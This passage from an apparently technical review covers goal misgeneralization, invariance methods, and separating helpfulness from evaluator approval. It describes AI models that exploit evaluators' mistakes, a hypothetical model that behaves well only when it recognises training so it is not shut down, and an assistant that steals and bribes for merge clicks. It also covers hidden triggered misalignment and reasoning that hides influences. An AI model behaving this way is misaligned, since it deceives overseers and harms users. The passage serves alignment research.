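Results in robotics are more favorable. *ProMix* (2026) mixes demonstrations from different robot datasets using group DRO on excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a reference model. Robots trained on its mixture succeeded in 76.2% of trials, compared with 64.1% when each dataset was sampled in proportion to its size, 68.4% with equal proportions, and 74.8% with Re-Mix, the leading earlier method. Without the reference model, the method put too much weight on the datasets with the highest loss, which are typically the noisiest.

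### Aligning gradients in reasoning distillation

In reasoning distillation, a small language model learns from the worked solutions of a larger one. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) try to stop the small model from tying a form of reasoning to one subject. They use GPT-4.5 to extract the logical structure of a problem and write four versions of the problem, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. Each subject serves as an environment, and 39,000 sets of four remained after filtering.

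At every step, the method computes one gradient per subject and multiplies each component of the average gradient by

exp(−τV)

where V is the variance of that component across the four subjects and τ is 0.5. If the four gradients for one parameter are all 1, V is zero and the update is unchanged. If they are 3, 3, −1 and −1, the average is also 1, but V is 4 and the update shrinks to 0.14.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and tested it on four reasoning benchmarks. These are the results on ARB, a set of graduate-level problems, with law and biology left out of training:

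| Training | Accuracy on ARB after the shift |
|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 65.1% |
| IRM | 69.1% |
| V-REx | 69.8% |
| Pareto-GS, the best competing gradient method | 73.2% |
| Gradient alignment, problems from one subject | 65.8% |
| Gradient alignment, unrelated problems grouped together | 73.6% |
| Four matched versions, gradients averaged without the mask | 75.1% |
| Full gradient alignment | 79.4% |

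The full method beats the ERM baseline by 14.3 points, but the mask accounts for only 4.3 of those points. Across three of the benchmarks, increasing the number of subjects from one to four added about 8 points without the mask, and the mask then added about 4 more. The rewritten problems therefore contributed about twice as much as the masked objective.

It is unclear why the baseline scored so low. Cheng and colleagues describe it as ordinary fine-tuning on the full set of rewritten problems. The version without the mask does nearly the same thing, yet it scored 10 points higher, at 75.1%. If that is the fairer figure for ordinary training on these data, then IRM, V-REx and Pareto-GS all did worse than ERM, as in many earlier comparisons.

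Tuning may also have favored the new method. All methods shared the same optimizer settings, although Cheng and colleagues observed that IRM's penalty is sensitive to the learning rate. They justify τ = 0.5 by accuracy on the shifted test sets, where other values gave accuracy 2 to 3 points lower, which amounts to oracle selection. The new method also takes about twice as long per pass through the data as standard fine-tuning.

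## What the record implies for giving an AI system its intended goal

Every objective compared so far scores a model mostly by its outputs on the training data. If two goals lead to the same output on every training input, the loss on each example is the same for both, and so is the average loss that ERM minimizes. Each group's loss is also the same, so group DRO and V-REx don't favor either goal. Neither does IRMv1's penalty, which depends only on the outputs and the correct answers.

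Some methods do use the network's internals. CORAL compares features and Fish compares gradients, so they can favor one of two networks that behave identically. But nothing in the training data ensures that the favored network has the intended goal. Unless someone supplies new information, the outcome depends on the learner's inductive biases, such as a tendency towards simple features.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this argument. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. They consider a training method that may return any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that differs substantially from it outside the training distributions, the method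 may return an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal after a shift. The proof does not establish how likely this is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents that do well in training than others, and this bias could favor either goal.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. Collecting the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. Layouts and obstacles vary between levels, but in training the coin is always beside the wall at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earn the same reward in every training level. Sorting these levels into environments for IRM would not help distinguish the two goals, because both fit the reward perfectly in every environment.

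To find out what the agent had learned, the researchers let it pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The part of the agent that chooses actions had thus learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

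When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably. Going right can miss a coin in the middle of a level, so ordinary training can learn from these levels without an invariance penalty. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might also help, but those methods would need the same variation in the coin's position.

Weaker variation had less effect. In a maze game, the agent learned to go to the upper right corner, where the cheese always was. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the corner's location until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading there still brought it close to the cheese.

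In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether color or shape mattered.

### Helping the user or winning approval

For a language model trained on human judgements, a more important pair of goals is "help the user" and "win the evaluator's approval". This pair is harder to separate than the coin and the wall. Moving the coin away from the wall creates examples that contradict "go right", but no comparison can contradict "win the evaluator's approval", because each label records which response the evaluator approved of.

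Suppose that evaluators choose the more helpful answer in 90% of comparisons about cooking and 70% of those about law, and that their mistakes are predictable, for example because they trust any answer with citations. A model that scores answers by helpfulness matches 90% of the labels for cooking and 70% for law, while one that scores them by expected approval matches all the labels.

ERM, group DRO, V-REx and IRM all select the second model. Group DRO does so because the model makes no errors even in its worst group. V-REx and IRM do so because approval has the same relation to the label in both subjects and helpfulness does not. By this field's definitions, approval is the invariant feature and helpfulness is the spurious one.

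Friedl and colleagues prove a similar result for questions whose answers the evaluator may get wrong. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally under all shifts gives the answers the evaluator would believe, even when the agent knows they are wrong. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may still produce such an agent. In one of their examples, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty. The labels fit both "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say". The two goals give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

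The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at the intended goal of producing correct answers.

Environments that could separate helpfulness from approval would have to include cases where the evaluator is wrong and another check reveals the error. For example, a program might look right to a reviewer but fail a hidden test, or a specialist might correct an ordinary evaluator's judgement. The test or the specialist then becomes the new evaluator, with fewer blind spots but not necessarily none. Using several kinds of evaluator could also help, because mistakes that only some of them make would vary between environments, though mistakes they all share would not. When nobody can check an answer, there is no way to supply the label that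 would separate the two goals.

There is also another kind of limit to what adding training environments can achieve. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, compare a model that does its task as intended with one that has a different goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The second model would behave exactly like the first in any situation it recognized as training, so adding more such situations would not reveal the difference.

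Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical programming assistant whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code. Writing useful code is the best way to get those clicks until the assistant becomes able to steal money and bribe people to click. They consider the details implausible, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

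### Whether scale removes causal confusion

If a few exceptions can be enough, larger models and more varied data might resolve many of these ambiguities without special effort. Some alignment researchers doubt this, arguing that ERM leaves models causally confused (wrong about what causes what) at any scale.

Suppose wealthy people are healthier and also take more vitamin supplements, which have no effect on health. Among the wealthy, 80% are healthy and 80% take supplements, compared with 40% and 20% of everyone else. Within each group, health and supplements are unrelated. The training records include supplements and health but not wealth. In a region where half the people are wealthy, 72% of those who take supplements are healthy, compared with 52% in a region where a tenth are wealthy. ERM on equally large samples from both regions predicts 65%, which is wrong for both. More records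 in the same proportions won't change this. The model needs the person's region as an input, or its training data must have the same share of wealthy people as the place where people will use it.

The error matters more when the model acts on its predictions. In the first region, 60% of all people are healthy. A model that treated the correlation as causal would predict that giving everyone supplements would raise this to 72%, but the share would stay at 60%. Language models similarly predict text that other people wrote during pretraining, then take actions that change the situation when they are used as assistants. If the same error affects the goal itself, a model might competently produce something that only used to accompany the intended result.

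One reply is that people also learn most of what they know about causes from reading, not from their own experiments. Pretraining data contain reports of clinical trials and explanations of why correlation isn't causation, and a model has to learn some of this to predict the text well. The reply is convincing about what a model can know but less so about what it will do, because a model might explain confounding correctly when asked and still rely on a correlation when it acts.

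Another reply is that compression favors true structure. This is plausible for large models, but a model that represents the cause can still use a shortcut. Wealth explains supplements, health and many other things, so when a model has to fit a lot of data, representing wealth should take less capacity than storing each correlation separately. A long document also often contains clues to the missing variable. But when wealth is hidden, supplements help to predict health, and the best predictor will use them. Color stays useful in Colored MNIST for the same reason. On Waterbirds, ERM networks rely on the background even though the training data include exceptions.

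Much therefore depends on whether later training can correct what pretraining got wrong. Results from last-layer retraining are encouraging, because they showed that a network can contain good features but give them bad weights. Reinforcement learning also lets a model act and observe the results, which gives it evidence about causes that a fixed text collection lacks, at least in the situations this training covers. Language models trained this way now act competently in many unfamiliar settings, so causal confusion has evidently not stopped them from becoming capable, though it could still affect which goal they pursue.

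### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with a large enough set of shifts. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Each shift is an intervention on the environment's variables, or a random mixture of interventions, and the agent is told which shift has occurred. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves.

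If the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, an observer can reconstruct, from the agent's decisions alone, a causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. When the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent might bet on whether a patient has an infection and earn 1 if it is right. The observer doesn't know the original probability of infection, p. A treatment is then introduced that leaves the infection in place with probability q and otherwise cures it. The probability of infection becomes pq, so the agent should bet on "infected" only if pq is above one half. If its bet changes at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. Repeating this after an intervention on another variable, such as giving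 every patient a certain drug, shows how that variable affects the infection.

The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on the environment but does not change it. These tasks include classification but not most games. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes two later extensions. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions that affect utility through the environment. Richens and others proved that an agent that can reach a rich enough set of multi-step goals in one fixed environment must have learned an approximate model of how that environment changes.

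This is good theoretical support for the aims of causal representation learning. It does not show that a particular causal method will work, or that ERM can't produce a causal model. An agent also can't learn such a model if the training data don't contain enough information to identify it.

The theorem also concerns an agent's knowledge, not its goals. Richens and Everitt assume a known, fixed utility function. They also prove that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. An agent that understood CoinRun perfectly would know that the coin and the wall are separate, and could use this knowledge to reach either one. Similarly, an assistant that understood its evaluator's mistakes could correct or exploit them. Friedl and colleagues likewise note that an agent with an accurate model of the world may still have adopted the wrong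 goal.

### Training several models and asking a person

When several models fit the training data equally well, a developer can try to find them and ask someone to choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, and minimizes the sum of three terms:

- the training loss of every head
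- λ₁ times the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads
- λ₂ times the difference between how often each head predicts each label and how often that label should occur

The second and third terms use unlabelled examples from the distribution where the model will be used. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone is not enough, because two heads that always give opposite answers are using the same feature. After training, a person labels the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that labels the most of these correctly.

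Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicted the label perfectly in training. A model with two heads reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% using 16 labels. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% together, and 36.0% when the researchers used labels to choose the better one. The labels were of little use unless the candidates included a model that had learned to predict from the bird.

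Another test used the stacked images of digits and vehicles from the research on simplicity bias, with the two halves perfectly correlated. DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy, while ERM, group DRO and JTT did no better than guessing. A single well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head. On the tumor images from WILDS, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. It did less well on the ordinary version of CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, which was higher than JTT's without group labels but far lower than JTT's when tuned with them.

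DivDis doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature in advance, but it needs unlabelled examples in which the spurious and intended features point to different labels. If every available photograph showed waterbirds on water, a head that used the bird and a head that used the background would make the same predictions. The penalty also pushes the heads' predictions towards independence, so the method may work less well when the two features remain strongly correlated in the new data. One of the heads also has to learn the intended feature, which is less certain when there are many possible features and only a few heads.

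Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, apply the same idea to the coin game. Their algorithm, ACE, first learns from levels with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards, and forms two hypotheses about what earned the reward in training. A person sees one image that scores highly under each hypothesis and picks the right one, which supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trains in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

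| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with some jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chooses | 71.7% |

The standard agent collected most of its coins by happening to run into them. ACE sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, so it had evidently learned to seek the coin to some extent, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Part of its lead over the standard agent may come from its additional training in the new levels. The result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it on only one game. Their evidence falls well short of the solution to goal misgeneralization promised in their title.

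This approach might separate helpfulness from approval, but it would need a better judge than the original evaluator. A model that had learned to be helpful and one that had learned to win approval would disagree precisely where the evaluator makes mistakes, so if a developer asked the same evaluator to settle those cases, it would choose the model that wins approval. The better judge might be needed for only a few cases. DivDis needed at most 16 labels in most of its experiments, and a developer could have experts spend weeks on 16 answers. That would be a real advance, provided that the experts could find the truth and that one of the candidate models had learned to be helpful.

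### Removing an unwanted concept during fine-tuning

A developer who can name the unwanted goal may be able to keep a model from learning it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, first finds directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of each activation along those directions. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the second axis, the rest of the network receives (3, 0). The removal affects both the model's output and the gradients, so training can't easily reduce the loss by relying on that concept.

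The method is attractive for ambiguous training data mainly because it needs no examples in which the wanted and unwanted behavior differ. But the developer has to know which concept to remove and find where the model represents it. If the wanted behavior depends on the same directions, removing them will damage that behavior too.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with several alternatives in nine experiments on five families of language models. In each experiment, the training answers showed a wanted and an unwanted trait at the same time. In one, the answers were written in French and gave reckless advice about extreme sports. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that a model picks up from narrow training data.

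In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative. They trained the model on data that included an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out after training. When all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" produced a model that answered in English but still used capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behavior.

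In a related method, Riché and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns the task, then discard it. The adapter's training data can come from an unrelated source. An adapter with random weights did not help, so the benefit depends on the trait the adapter has learned.

Averaged over the nine experiments, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off than inoculation prompting between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The adapters gave the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty was large and no version was best at both. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to concept ablation because Riché and colleagues were testing their own method, and they chose the best of several variants for three of the competing methods but list only one version of concept ablation.

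In three experiments, a prompt could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, which in one case was writing in a cipher the model had not yet learned. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these experiments, and concept ablation did slightly better.

A more worrying weakness of inoculation prompting was that models that behaved well in standard tests showed the unwanted trait again when their instructions resembled the one used in training, even if the new instruction told them not to be malicious. The basic adapter did not create such triggers in these experiments, though a variant that preserved more of the wanted trait did. A model that has lost a trait and one that shows it only after certain words can give identical results on an ordinary test, so identical behavior is a problem in testing too.

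These methods are also hard to apply when the unintended goal is approval. The developer would need to separate the model's representation of what the evaluator will believe from its representation of what is true. The developer could not remove the first entirely, because a helpful assistant needs some understanding of what people believe to explain things to them. Work on reward models has also shown that removing one bias can strengthen another.

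### Three readings of the record

Some people could conclude from this record that alignment needs a theory of generalization that nobody has. The argument from identical behavior supports this conclusion, since it applies to every objective that depends only on outputs, no matter how much data there is. Existing theory is also weak where it would be most useful. The guarantees for IRM do not extend to general nonlinear models, where a predictor can look invariant in training and behave like ERM elsewhere. No one can reliably predict which of several equally good solutions a network will learn. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing an architecture or training method to suit a dataset still relies largely on trial and error.

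This reading goes too far when it treats a possible failure as a likely one. The theorems by Friedl and colleagues about ambiguous training show that a method may return the wrong agent if it doesn't favor one capable agent over another, but not that gradient descent on a pretrained model usually does so. The theorems also cover only methods that depend on behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. Engineers have also often made systems reliable before they had a complete theory, by removing particular ambiguities as they found them.

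A more optimistic reading is that good data, pretraining and testing will be enough to give a system its intended goal, as they have mostly been enough for classifiers. The coin experiments support this reading, and so do results from a game that Shah and colleagues describe. In the game, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem. In the hospital experiment with a planted shortcut, a suitable validation set helped more than any change of algorithm.

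In each of these cases, however, someone knew what the right behavior was and could recognize it. That is easy when the task is to pick up a coin, but evaluators can't always tell whether an answer helped. Someone also has to think of the relevant variation, and Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for its user's meetings and later tries to talk the user out of a video call. Many successes in the controlled comparisons also depended on choosing the model with labels from the test environment or one like it. Developers have no such labels for situations that nobody has foreseen or can judge.

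Testing a model can include reading its written reasoning, which sometimes reveals an influence that its final answer doesn't. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a 2026 study by Young of reasoning models that received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in 0.5% of those cases. Written reasoning can also omit an influence. In an earlier study, the correct option in the examples was always "A", and models wrote justifications for "A" without mentioning the pattern.

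Results on image classifiers may be weak evidence about goals. A classifier that mislabels a cow on a beach has failed to recognize something, whereas a language model may fully understand what its developers want. Developers can also describe the intended goal to a language model in words, which they can't do with a ResNet. The word "goal" is also less clear than "label". Shah and colleagues use it for any task that a model's behavior can be seen as solving, without assuming that the model represents the goal internally. In CoinRun, two parts of one agent had learned different things.

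But the argument from identical behavior doesn't depend on images, and similar failures occur in other systems. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?". They also describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When a partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing reward.

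The image benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often a language model will learn an unintended goal. ERM's good average on DomainBed is not evidence that a model will usually learn the intended one, because most of those datasets contain no feature that competes with the label in the way that approval competes with helpfulness. Nor does ERM's failure on Colored MNIST suggest that the wrong goal is the usual result, since that dataset was deliberately built with a shortcut that was more accurate in training than the digit's shape. The examples of misgeneralized goals have the same limitation. Shah and colleagues designed many of theirs to produce the failure, and they call for systematic work on how common it is in practice and how it changes with scale.
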